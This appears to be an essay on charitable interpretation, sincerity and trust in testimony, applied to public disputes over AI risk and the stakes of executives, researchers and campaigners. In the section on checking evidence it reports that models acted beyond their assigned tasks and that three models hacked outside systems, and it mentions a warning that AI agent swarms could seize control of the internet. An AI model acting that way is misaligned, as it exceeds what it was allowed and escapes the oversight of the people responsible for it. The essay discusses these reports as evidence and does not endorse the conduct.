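# Charitable interpretation in disputes over AI risk, and what it costs

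## What it means to be charitable, and why AI risk makes it hard

Charity in argument means giving a speaker the benefit of the doubt. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. Stevens's *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* describes a rule, taught in most critical thinking textbooks, that readers should take an argument to offer stronger rather than weaker reasons when the wording and background allow it, even if the weaker reading came to mind first. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and held that nobody could interpret a stranger's language without assuming that the stranger sees the world more or less correctly. Everyday usage is much looser, and people who ask for charity may want listeners to accept that a speaker is honest, means well, or knows the subject.

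The looseness does damage in disputes over AI risk, the possibility that AI systems do serious harm, from biased decisions and fraud to the loss of human control over AI and even human extinction. Many people in these disputes have money or careers at stake. Some executives warn that their own products may be dangerous, while others with just as much at stake call the fear overblown. Most listeners can't check either claim, so they judge the speaker instead, and then it matters a good deal what exactly they are judging.

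### Four presumptions

A presumption is a starting assumption that stands until evidence overturns it. Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* works this way: it asks the site's volunteer editors to presume decent intentions in one another, but not to keep it up in the face of obvious evidence to the contrary. At least four different presumptions go by the name of charity:

- that the speaker means something reasonable by the words (acting on this one is charitable interpretation in the strict sense);
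- that the speaker believes what they say, which is the presumption of sincerity;
- that the speaker's motives are decent;
- that the speaker is reliable, meaning that what they say on the subject tends to be true, whether or not they believe it.

Suppose the head of an AI company tells a parliamentary committee, "Within two years a model like ours could get away from us, and nobody will be able to switch it off." This could sensibly mean that a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) might copy itself onto computers outside the company, and that people could then stop it only by shutting down machines that hospitals and banks need.

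An executive could mean exactly this without believing it. She might think models are nowhere near such a feat, want a licensing law that would shut out smaller rivals, and have been wrong in her last five forecasts. Her sentence would still make sense, but it would have nothing else in its favor.

Or the executive sincerely believes it, but his belief is absurd. He imagines a program that keeps running after someone has cut the power to every computer on Earth. He also timed the speech to ruin a former business partner, and his forecasts are as bad as hers.

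A person can also have decent motives without being honest, reliable or coherent. Imagine an executive who fears for her grandchildren. She thinks the danger is twenty years off, but she tells a committee that AI could get away from us in two, because politicians ignore anything beyond the next election. She has no record of getting such predictions right, and when a committee member asks what "get away" means, she can't give a coherent answer.

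That leaves reliability. This time the executive reads the sentence from a card written by the company's testers, whose cards have been right for years. He thinks the sentence is rubbish, has only a silly idea of what it means, and reads it out because he expects alarm to raise the value of his shares. A committee that believed the card would still do well, because the testers are reliable.

*Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) is about testimony, which means any assertion offered to others as a ground for belief. Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent on the point, in the sense that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. A speaker can therefore fail to be trustworthy by lying or by making an honest mistake, and Fricker thinks both are perfectly possible whenever anyone asserts anything. Motive isn't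 part of the definition, so a spiteful person can still be trustworthy about a statement.

The card-reading executive fails Fricker's test, but his listeners end up with a true belief. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a more lifelike case, which Zimmerman (2008), in a review of her book *Learning from Words*, finds her most compelling on the subject. A schoolteacher believes the creation story in Genesis is literally true, while admitting that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. Because she wants to keep her religion out of the classroom, she teaches her pupils the scientific account of the Earth's age and the origin of species. It is hard to deny that the pupils learn these facts from her, though she doesn't believe them. Zimmerman accepts the case but doubts that it should change how people listen, because liars and flatterers vastly outnumber teachers like this one. A listener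 who discounts statements that the speaker doesn't believe will usually be right to. It seems sensible to conclude that sincerity is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, but that knowing a speaker is insincere is normally a good reason to stop relying on them.

Public argument about AI tends to confuse the presumption that a speaker is sincere with the presumption that the speaker is right. In "She'll make a fortune out of this, so she can't believe it, so it's false", neither step follows. In the friendlier version, "he gave up a fortune to tell us this, so he means it, so it's true", the first step is reasonable but the second doesn't follow.

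"Good faith" and "bad faith" need separate definitions because they don't correspond to any one item on the list. *“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* defines arguing in good faith as representing one's own beliefs and intentions genuinely, and bad faith as misrepresenting them on purpose. Davis (2023), in *Assume Bad Faith*, defines bad faith as a gap between the reasons people show and the reasons they have (whether the gap must be deliberate is in dispute). Neither definition involves ill will. In Davis's example, an enemy soldier in uniform who shoots at you is acting in good faith, since his uniform shows that he is an enemy, while a soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire is acting in bad faith. An executive could therefore sincerely believe a warning and still argue in bad faith, say by presenting a licensing law purely as a matter of public safety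 when its real attraction is that it would keep out rivals.

### Who is talking, and what they stand to gain or lose

The sums at the companies are enormous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that staff had options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, these were together worth nearly $250 billion, in a company with about 5,300 employees. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) estimates that the seven founders held about $99 billion in stock even at the earlier private price. They have pledged to give most of it away, though the filing describes the pledge as voluntary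 and revocable.

Warnings about AI risk can benefit the companies that give them. Experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), thought that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appeared to want public favor and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says that talk of extinction helps with hiring, because it makes the work sound important, and with investment, because it makes the technology sound powerful. Serazio (2026) makes a similar point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, and suspicions of this kind fed a loud quarrel over company warnings in autumn 2026. But a warning can also scare off customers, or bring on rules that cost more than the publicity was worth. Reassurance keeps sales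 going and regulators away, but it looks terrible if something then goes wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), says that he isn't worried, but he also runs a $3 billion AI company, as Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

Staff who quit to warn about AI risk are in a different position. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested. That is decent evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He also gained something by resigning, since his resignation post went viral and gave him an audience that few researchers have.

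Independent researchers depend on grants, invitations and reputation, even though they don't make money from AI sales. Warning about AI used to harm them professionally. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* quotes a complaint from people who worry about uncontrollable AI that if you speak up, "you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person", with consequences for your job prospects. By 2026 the same warnings could get a scientist a hearing almost anywhere. Researchers who have spent years telling the public that catastrophe is close, or that it is a fantasy, have reputations tied to those views.

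Another group, often working under the name of AI ethics, criticizes present harms such as bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and energy use. These critics warn about AI too, but they often play down the danger of extinction. Many are hostile to AI safety, the field concerned with AI slipping out of human control. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, attributes much of this hostility to competition for attention and money. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*, companies fired people for raising present harms, and often the same companies now invest heavily in AI safety. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than talk of surveillance or AI in warfare.

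It isn't clear that the competition is real. Häggström, who says openly that he sympathizes with the safety side, cites two early studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics probably gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023, after that spring's burst of publicity about extinction. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive, and Grunewald's figures have many other possible causes. Even if the competition isn't real, fearing a loss can distort someone's judgment about as much as suffering one.

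Investors mostly want the companies to grow. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are among those whose Anthropic holdings soared. Google also competes with Anthropic, so its interests are mixed. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who also co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

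Campaigners have less money at stake, but their position may be the hardest to change. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. Donors and supporters back such a campaign because they think the danger is serious, so a campaigner who decided that it was small would be out of a job. Campaigners against regulation are in the same position, because their backers expect to hear that the real threat is excessive caution. Some organizations also have an indirect interest in AI companies' success. Nonprofits are preparing to expand in the hope of gifts from newly rich shareholders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and a charity counting on such a gift has a reason to want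 the share price to rise. Journalists, meanwhile, gain from alarm because it draws readers.

Officials who warn about AI risk can win votes from a worried public and gain new powers, but they can also lose economic growth. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. AI has been a major driver of growth in the US economy under him, and he has struck deals that tie the economy more closely to the success of Silicon Valley firms.

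Nearly everyone in the argument has an interest in saying what they say, so a listener can't use that alone to decide whom to believe.

### Why listeners have to take someone's word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses the general puzzle of why a hearer should ever just take a speaker's word, when speakers can lie, make mistakes or put things badly. In daily life, people mostly get around this by looking for themselves, asking somebody else, or waiting to see what happens. Each of those is harder than usual with AI risk.

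Checking the evidence is hard because the companies hold much of it. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI said some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them. Three Anthropic models had hacked into outside systems. Such incidents are about the best evidence available on whether AI can evade its controls, and the public account of them comes largely from the firms whose models were involved. Outsiders have no good way to tell how many other incidents went unreported, or how alarming they looked to people inside the companies. The US government tests some models through a small agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but companies submit them voluntarily.

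Waiting is no better, since the worst outcomes have never happened. A weather forecaster builds up a record within weeks, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and even warnings about nearer events are hard to score. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six months to a year AI agents working as a swarm could be capable of seizing control of the internet if companies didn't put more time into safeguards. If the year passes without incident, he may have been wrong, the companies may have listened, or the danger may have been real but not come about.

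Asking somebody else leads back to the people in the previous section, whose disagreement about the danger affects what they think of each other. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that how likely people think out-of-control AI is affects how willing they are to credit those who worry about it with good faith. People who think the danger is imaginary need to explain why intelligent people profess to fear it, and the easiest explanation is that the fear is a sales pitch. The effect also works in reverse. Häggström finds the AI ethicists' arguments against extinction risk so weak that he looks for psychological reasons why they hold the view, including political ideology and the habit of joking about science fiction, though he labels this part speculative. In both cases the listener's judgment of the speaker follows from an opinion about AI, so it can't count as new evidence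 about AI.

A listener who dismisses an honest, well-founded warning as marketing loses information that may not be available anywhere else. But a listener who trusts every earnest speaker will eventually act on an honest mistake, which could as easily be a false reassurance as a false alarm. When does assuming that a speaker is sincere help a listener reach the truth, and when does it mislead them?

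## Reading an argument at its strongest

Listeners have to work out what a speaker is claiming before they can judge whether the speaker is sincere or right. This is usually easy, but people sometimes leave out premises, use ambiguous words or exaggerate for effect, and the listener then has to choose between several readings of the same remark. Some philosophers think nobody can avoid choosing the charitable reading, while others think people choose it far too often, but they mostly have different kinds of charity in mind.

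### Why some charity is unavoidable

In 1960, the philosopher W.V.O. Quine asked how a linguist could translate the language of a people that no outsider had ever spoken with. As Govier recounts in *A New Approach to Charity* (1987), Quine distrusted any translation that made the people talk nonsense, because a bad translation is more likely than a people that foolish. If the linguist's dictionary implies that they point at rabbits and call them rivers, the linguist should correct the dictionary. Quine thought that neighbors interpret each other the same way. When the man next door calls a warm jacket "cool", we conclude that he uses the word differently from us.

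Davidson made this into a general argument, which Lewiński sets out in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012). Suppose an English speaker hears Kurt say "Es regnet" and wants to know what it means. Knowing what Kurt believes about the weather would help, but the obvious way to find that out is to understand what he says. Davidson's solution was to hold Kurt's beliefs fixed, by assuming he can tell when it's raining, and then work out what his words mean. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it's raining near him and rejects it otherwise, it probably means that it's raining. Without the assumption, it could just as well mean "it's dry", said by a man who is always wrong about the weather, so Davidson thought nobody could do without charity.

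It doesn't follow that we should give an executive's argument its best reading. Kurt can be right about rain and wrong about a great deal else, and Davidson allowed for this. He thought that disagreement only makes sense against a background of massive agreement. Two people who quarrel over whether AI could cause human extinction already agree about what a computer is, what dying is and thousands of other things. The rule in textbooks on argument applies only once they share this background, and it concerns the point they disagree on. A listener who ignores the rule may be unfair, or may waste her time attacking something the speaker can easily fix, but as Govier points out, she still understands the language.

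Too much charity can stop a reader from understanding. Govier takes an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, in which Hegel writes that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel apparently believed that motion *was* contradictory, so a translator who softened the wording to clear him of contradicting himself would remove his point. Thagard and Nisbett recommend that readers start by assuming that people make sense, and give up that assumption when there is good evidence that they don't.

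### From a loose remark to an argument

Govier divides interpretation into six decisions. The reader decides whether a passage contains an argument, which sentences are its premises and conclusion, what any ambiguous words mean, what standard of reasoning the argument has to meet, whether the arguer left something unsaid, and if so what. Each decision may have more than one defensible answer, so even a short passage can be read as several different arguments.

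In one of Govier's examples, the government of Manitoba complained that Atomic Energy of Canada had offered no evidence that its plan for storing radioactive waste was safe. The company's president replied that all the evidence showed that the waste could go safely into deep underground vaults. "Safely" could mean with no risk or with a small, acceptable risk. The wording doesn't show which is meant, and only the second reading has much chance of being true, so Govier chooses that one. Under her policy, which she calls moderate charity, readers first consider the wording, the context and what they know about the speaker, and use plausibility to choose a reading only when those leave the meaning unclear.

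Govier is less generous to the newspaper columnist William Gold. Writing about the Soviet bloc's boycott of the 1984 Olympics, Gold argued that it was worth losing the Games to keep the superpowers' conflict short of total war. One of his premises was that nuclear weapons would not disappear. A generous reader might add "in the foreseeable future", but Gold stated this as a certainty, so Govier leaves it unchanged. He also claimed that every totalitarian regime seeks dominion over its neighbors, which was not true of Albania at the time. Govier doesn't repair this bad argument because she worries that Gold's many readers could accept a claim because its modest version is plausible, then come away believing the bold one. Readers should likewise judge the claim as stated when an executive says that nobody will ever lose control of AI, or when a campaigner says that AI will certainly kill us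 all.

Textbooks often recommend something stronger. Michael Scriven's *Reasoning* (1976), the classic source, tells readers to interpret a passage as what a sensible person would more likely have meant, partly out of fairness and partly because an opponent can easily repair a badly worded argument. The logician Ralph Johnson complained that this went beyond charity and became "welfare".

Adler's *Why Be Charitable?* offers a better defense of charity, that it helps people find the truth. He borrows an idea from Karl Popper's philosophy of science, that a severe test reveals more than a gentle one. A critic who refutes a clumsy version of an argument may have found only a fault in its wording, but if she refutes the best version, that whole line of reasoning is probably hopeless. Adler doesn't think every view deserves this much work, since inquiry would be swamped if very implausible ideas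 always got a hearing.

Govier objects that a critic who swaps a speaker's bad premise for a good one learns what follows from the good premise, which isn't what the speaker argued. That seems right, but it mainly shows that critics have two different jobs, rather than refuting Adler. A committee that wants to know whether AI systems could escape human control should look for the best arguments, whoever made them. If it wants to know whether a particular witness made a good argument, it must stick to what the witness said. Govier has since granted that she should have paid more attention to defenses like Adler's, though she thinks they would still support only moderate charity.

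Her own defense starts from the purpose of arguing. People who argue are normally trying to give good reasons for things they believe, so listeners can presume this unless there is evidence otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover a twenty-second television advertisement, because everyone knows that its makers aren't trying to persuade by reasoning. It's less clear whether it covers an AI company's essay about the dangers of its own products, which may be both an argument and an advertisement.

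Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, thinks listeners owe speakers more than Govier asks. Someone who joins an argument is at least pretending to take the other person's reasons into account. If he then makes no effort to find out what they are, he deceives her and treats his own reasons as more important than hers. Often he should just ask her what she means, but she may be unable to put it any better, he may not notice a second reading, and on social media he may have no decent chance to ask. Other duties can outweigh this one, and how much effort he owes depends on the kind of conversation. Stevens is especially concerned about people who argue clumsily through no fault of their own. Stevens accepts that a skilled speaker who can't be bothered to be clear deserves less charity, and this presumably covers many executives, politicians and professional campaigners.

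When two people are arguing, an onlooker may also be unable to read both of them charitably. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity. He imagines a student who says the weekend wasn't so bad, because "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. His friend asks how many. If "some" can mean one, the student's premise holds and his friend seems to be quibbling. If it means at least three, as it usually would, the friend's objection may be sound.

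He also shows that "strongest" is ambiguous, because making a premise easier to defend can make the argument worse. In "Don't trust him, he's a liar", the premise is almost certainly true if a liar is anyone who has ever lied, but then it gives hardly any reason for distrust. If a liar is someone who lies habitually, the premise gives a good reason but needs proof.

Lewiński concludes that people in a dispute have no duty to read each other charitably. They may raise the easiest objection, as long as the reading they attack is plausible in context. Only an outside analyst needs the principle of charity, and only as a last resort. Which side should benefit from it depends on the setting. He is critical of speakers who are deliberately vague so that they can suggest a dramatic claim and retreat to a modest one if challenged. In arguments about AI, both "the risks are serious" and "there's no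 real evidence of danger" are well suited to this tactic.

### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

In her more recent paper, Stevens distinguishes two ways of being charitable. One is to look for a version of the argument that you yourself find strong. She calls this egocentric charity, and it is close to steelmanning, which means answering the strongest version of a position, even one its holder didn't give. The other is to work out why the argument seems strong to the speaker. She calls this emic charity, borrowing a term from anthropology, and it is close to what it takes to pass the economist Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test, in which you try to state an opponent's view so well that its holders take you for one of them.

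Suppose a preacher says AI is dangerous because it usurps the place of God. An atheist engineer might steelman this as a warning about giving too much power to one machine. To pass the test, she would have to explain what usurping God's place means and why it would be terrible even if the machine behaved perfectly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a procedure that calls for some of both skills. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) he credits it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and sets out four steps for a critic:

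1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they thank you and wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that most people would dispute.
3. Mention anything you have learned from them.
4. Only then say a word of criticism.

Asking the other person to approve a restatement of their argument is a good procedure for a critic who has the time. It keeps out hostile caricatures, but the person might happily approve a version that is better than anything they had in mind.

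Rob Bensinger wants people to drop the idea of charity altogether. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he complains that charity mixes up being friendly with having accurate beliefs about other people, when what somebody believes is a factual question. He thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but changes the subject in most arguments. He would rather people stayed civil, watched for their own bias against opponents and tried to pass each other's ideological Turing tests.

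He quotes two people whose arguments have been steelmanned by others. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large sums of charitable money toward AI safety, found that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, thinks that people usually steelman when they think the other person is a fool. If you want to look for better arguments, he says, "don't drag the other person into it".

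Zack Davis, who wrote *Assume Bad Faith*, thinks Bensinger has things backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), Davis says he usually wants to know about the world much more than about other people's pictures of it. He couldn't pass the test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and this doesn't bother him much. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on *his* views first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. When a criticism of his ideas is faulty, he wants to repair it, in case the repaired version exposes a real weakness. Programmers routinely do the same when a colleague suggests a change to the code, adjusting the suggestion and using it without anyone taking offense.

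Davis does see a use for the test when somebody keeps misrepresenting him or seems dishonest about their motives. He also admits that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and that in those cases they should try the test first. But he thinks that needing the test is a sign that the conversation has gone wrong.

A commenter on Davis's post asked how anyone can steelman ideas they don't understand. Davis's programmer could answer that she can fix a colleague's broken suggestion without knowing why he wrote it, though she can't be confident that the fixed version is what he meant.

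Which skill is normal and which is niche depends on what people are trying to find out. If they want to know whether AI could cause human extinction, it doesn't matter who made which argument, and Davis's approach is better. But a steelman can only mislead people who want to know what the head of a company believes and what she will do next. People arguing about AI risk constantly switch between these questions, often within a sentence, so the test is probably needed more often than Davis thinks.

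Stevens advises listeners both to understand the speaker's own view and to steelman it, normally in that order. A listener who only steelmans may never notice the speaker's actual reason, which might have been a good one, while one who only wants to understand the speaker never asks whether he is right. So the listener should find out why the argument persuades the speaker, then see whether any version that keeps his reason persuades her too. If none does, she has found a genuine objection to the argument.

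### When an argument gets better than it was

Sometimes the listener answers an argument that the speaker didn't make. Suppose a lobbyist says AI can't be dangerous because it's only mathematics. A sympathetic columnist writes that the lobbyist has a point, because today's systems have no lasting goals of their own and so have no reason to resist control. That is an argument, but the lobbyist didn't make it. Or suppose a campaigner says the machines will wake up and hate us, and an admirer presents this as the theory that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

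In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, Aikin and Casey (2016) call this an iron man when it is inappropriate, by analogy with the straw man, which is an unfairly weak version of an opponent's argument. In both examples, readers come away thinking the speaker has thought hard about AI, and the speaker doesn't find out what was wrong with the original argument. The columnist is also likely to mispredict the lobbyist's behavior. She will expect him to start worrying once AI systems acquire lasting goals, but he won't, because he thinks mathematics can't hurt anyone.

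A generous misreading can also silence people. Stevens notes that it is even harder to protest against than a hostile one, because the person who complains seems ungrateful. For example, a critic might want a company to stop selling software that screens job applicants, and the company might thank her for her valuable call for better testing. If she says she didn't ask for that, she sounds difficult, and meanwhile the software stays on sale.

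Demands for charity can do similar damage. Bensinger observes that people can dismiss almost any objection that makes a position look absurd by saying "you're being uncharitable", without having to offer a better reading. The critic can reasonably ask for one.

Good arguments are still worth making. The columnist could have written that the lobbyist's argument was poor but reminded her of a better one. Yudkowsky suggests doing something similar in conversation, by telling the other person that you accept their conclusion for a different reason and asking whether that is enough to go on with. They may say no, because the rest of their case depends on the original reason.

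### "That's just marketing"

Suppose the head of an AI company tells an audience that AI could wipe out humanity, and a heckler shouts, "That's just marketing!" The heckler has given a reason but no conclusion. He might mean that the executive is lying, that there is no danger, or only that nobody should be impressed. "Just" might mean "and nothing else" or be there for emphasis.

A weak version of his argument would be that everyone who warns about extinction is selling something, so AI can't be dangerous. This is easy to refute, because some of the people who warn have nothing to sell, and salespeople sometimes tell the truth. A man selling fireworks may boast that they could take your hand off, and be right. Attributing this version to the heckler would be a straw man unless he accepts it, but writing it down is still useful because it makes the slip from "they profit from saying it" to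 "it's false" much easier to see.

Taken literally, the heckler's remark means that the executive talks about extinction only to sell AI. That is a claim about one man's motives, and it could be true even if AI were extremely dangerous. This is the version to answer when replying to the heckler, preferably after asking him, "Do you mean that he doesn't believe it?" A listener can check it against evidence such as what the executive says in private, or whether he gave the same warning before he had anything to sell. Only evidence like this can show whether the charge is true of real companies.

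A stronger version of the argument might be that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Companies would therefore have a reason to encourage such talk even if the danger were small, so their executives' warnings alone shouldn't do much to convince anyone. This argument doesn't require anyone to be lying, since companies can also profit from sincere warnings.

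The strengthened version is the one to use when deciding how much to learn from a company's warning. But it's a different argument from the heckler's, and whoever builds it should take responsibility for it. It gives no reason to think AI is safe, so a critic who wins agreement to it can't then go back to saying there is nothing to worry about. It applies equally to reassurance, which companies also profit from, so an executive's calm shouldn't be very convincing either. The strengthened version doesn't settle how little weight such warnings and reassurances should get.

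## How much to believe a speaker who has a stake

Most people believe a claim a little less when they learn that the speaker profits from it, but it is hard to decide how much less to believe it. If the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe, her stake might be a reason to disregard the warning, to believe it slightly less, or even to believe it more if the warning is bad for business. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether listeners should trust speakers by default, and how much a stake should change a listener's belief depends partly on the answer.

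### Must a speaker earn trust?

David Hume thought that people believe what others tell them because experience has shown that it usually turns out to be true. He valued testimony, remarking that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but he wanted trust in it to rest on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this family of views reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater (a defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief).

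Reductionists disagree about what experience must show before we can trust testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tend to say true things. C.A.J. Coady objected that nobody could collect it, since checking what people say about history, medicine and biology would take far too long, and most of the checks would rely on somebody else's word. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too mixed to have one level of reliability. Your friends are probably excellent sources on what music they like and much worse on politics. She defends local reductionism, which requires the hearer to have reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion.

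That can be a lot to ask. A traveler who has just arrived in a foreign country asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing his directions. Young children have had no chance to check their parents' record either, and Fricker makes an exception for them.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, held that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. Coady and Tyler Burge defend modern versions, in which trust is the default. Burge's principle is that a person may accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Critics think this permits gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder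 has no reason either to doubt or to believe the aliens, and it would be odd to take their word for it.

Fricker thinks a listener needs positive reasons to believe any speaker. An executive's stake mostly makes those reasons harder to find, though a long record of accurate forecasts might still supply them. For Burge, the listener starts with a presumption in favor of believing the speaker, and the stake has to be strong enough to overturn it. Not every incentive can do that, or the presumption would cover hardly anyone. A baker gains by saying the bread is fresh, and a doctor earns money from the illness she diagnoses. The sensible reading of Burge is that a stake defeats the presumption to the extent that the speaker would have said the same thing even if it were false.

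An executive's stake in a claim takes away our reason to believe it on her word, but it gives us no reason to think the claim is false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a similar case. A driver rests in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone describes the make and color of each passing car. He then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He has lost his reason to believe the descriptions, but he has not gained a reason to think the cars were some other color. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, draws a similar distinction between lacking good grounds to trust an expert's sincerity and having good grounds to distrust her.

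Goldman points out that default trust doesn't help when two experts contradict each other. The listener may start out entitled to believe either of them, but she can't believe both, so she has to find out more about them. Disputes over AI risk are often like this. Goldman thinks listeners can learn about the experts without first settling the argument between Hume's followers and Reid's. That seems right, since both groups end up asking what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

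### How well people detect lies

Ordinary listeners don't demand proof of honesty, but they don't believe everything they hear either. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They compare listening to walking down a crowded street, where people can trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else. Vigilance of this kind supports trust and rules out only blind trust.

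Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance toward the source from vigilance toward the content. Like Fricker's trustworthy speaker, a good source has to be both competent and honest, and both can vary with the circumstances. You might trust Joan on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression. In one experiment they describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made with no time limit. The experiment did not show that the quick judgments were accurate.

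The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people are less watchful than this. According to his truth-default theory, which he summarizes for general readers in *When to believe lies*, people don't even consider that they might be deceived until something triggers the thought, such as noticing that the speaker has a motive. Sperber and colleagues ask how people could notice such a trigger if they weren't already on the lookout.

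The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people automatically believe what they are told. Daniel Gilbert's group told people that they were learning Hopi words and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed first and checked later. But it matters little whether a monishna is a star, and when another group used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. However, Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that real participants in experiments almost never suspect research assistants who pose as fellow participants.

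The two theories predict much the same thing for a company executive talking about her own products, because her stake is obvious. Their predictions differ when the stake is hidden. If Levine is right, an audience that doesn't know who funds a think tank will usually believe it.

Suspicion doesn't make people good at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would normally give 50%. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Levine reports that suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest statements, so they are no more accurate overall. Part of the trouble is that nearly everyone misjudges smooth liars and awkward honest people.

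These experiments usually contain as many lies as truths. If only ten statements in a hundred were lies, people with the same abilities would correctly identify about five of the lies and mistake about 35 of the truths for lies. Seven out of eight accusations would be wrong. Watching an executive's face for signs of insincerity is therefore close to useless.

Knowing the speaker's incentives can be far more useful. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond, Howard and colleagues had 32 students describe their favorite or least favorite high school course. Beforehand, an instructor told each student that they could claim to like or dislike the course, but that one answer would let them leave at once and the other would mean watching a clock for fifteen more minutes. All 32 gave the convenient answer, which for half of them was a lie. People who watched videos of both the offer and the description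 told the lies from the truths 99% of the time. In follow-up experiments, people who saw only the offer were right 97% of the time, and people who saw and heard only the description were right 58% of the time. Adding silent video of the speaker to the offer lowered accuracy from 97% to 76%, because judges gave weight to body language when the incentive was already a perfect clue.

Knowing an AI executive's incentives doesn't reveal a lie in the same way. The judges could tell from the instructor's offer whether the course was a favorite, so they knew which answer would be a lie. An audience listening to a warning about AI knows at most which answer benefits the speaker. The speaker's motive to warn is a motive to lie only if the danger isn't real, and the audience is trying to find out whether it is.

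A speaker's motive can still be a useful reason to look harder at what they say. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people, nearly all of them students, a woman's statement accusing a coworker of attempted sexual assault. Its three versions ranged from a rich account, with the small complications and gaps typical of real memories, to a much barer one. Some readers also learned that the coworker had recently won a promotion over her and that the two had quarreled. Readers who knew of no motive believed all three versions about equally. Learning of the motive lowered the share who believed the two weaker versions from about 80% to 50%, but did not affect belief in the richest one. The study tested only one invented case, and a detailed story can be false, but going back to the content seems the right response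 when there is enough of it to examine.

### Arguments and assertions

A listener can accept some statements without trusting the speaker. Sperber and colleagues mention someone who says, in French, that he can say a few words in French. Any competent reader can likewise check a mathematical proof, even one published by a notorious liar. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that arguments in general differ from other attempts to inform people. If I tell you there is a seashell in my pocket, you believe it because I said so, but if I give you an argument, I want you to accept the conclusion because it follows. In Grice's words, "The premises, not trust in [the speaker], are supposed to do the work."

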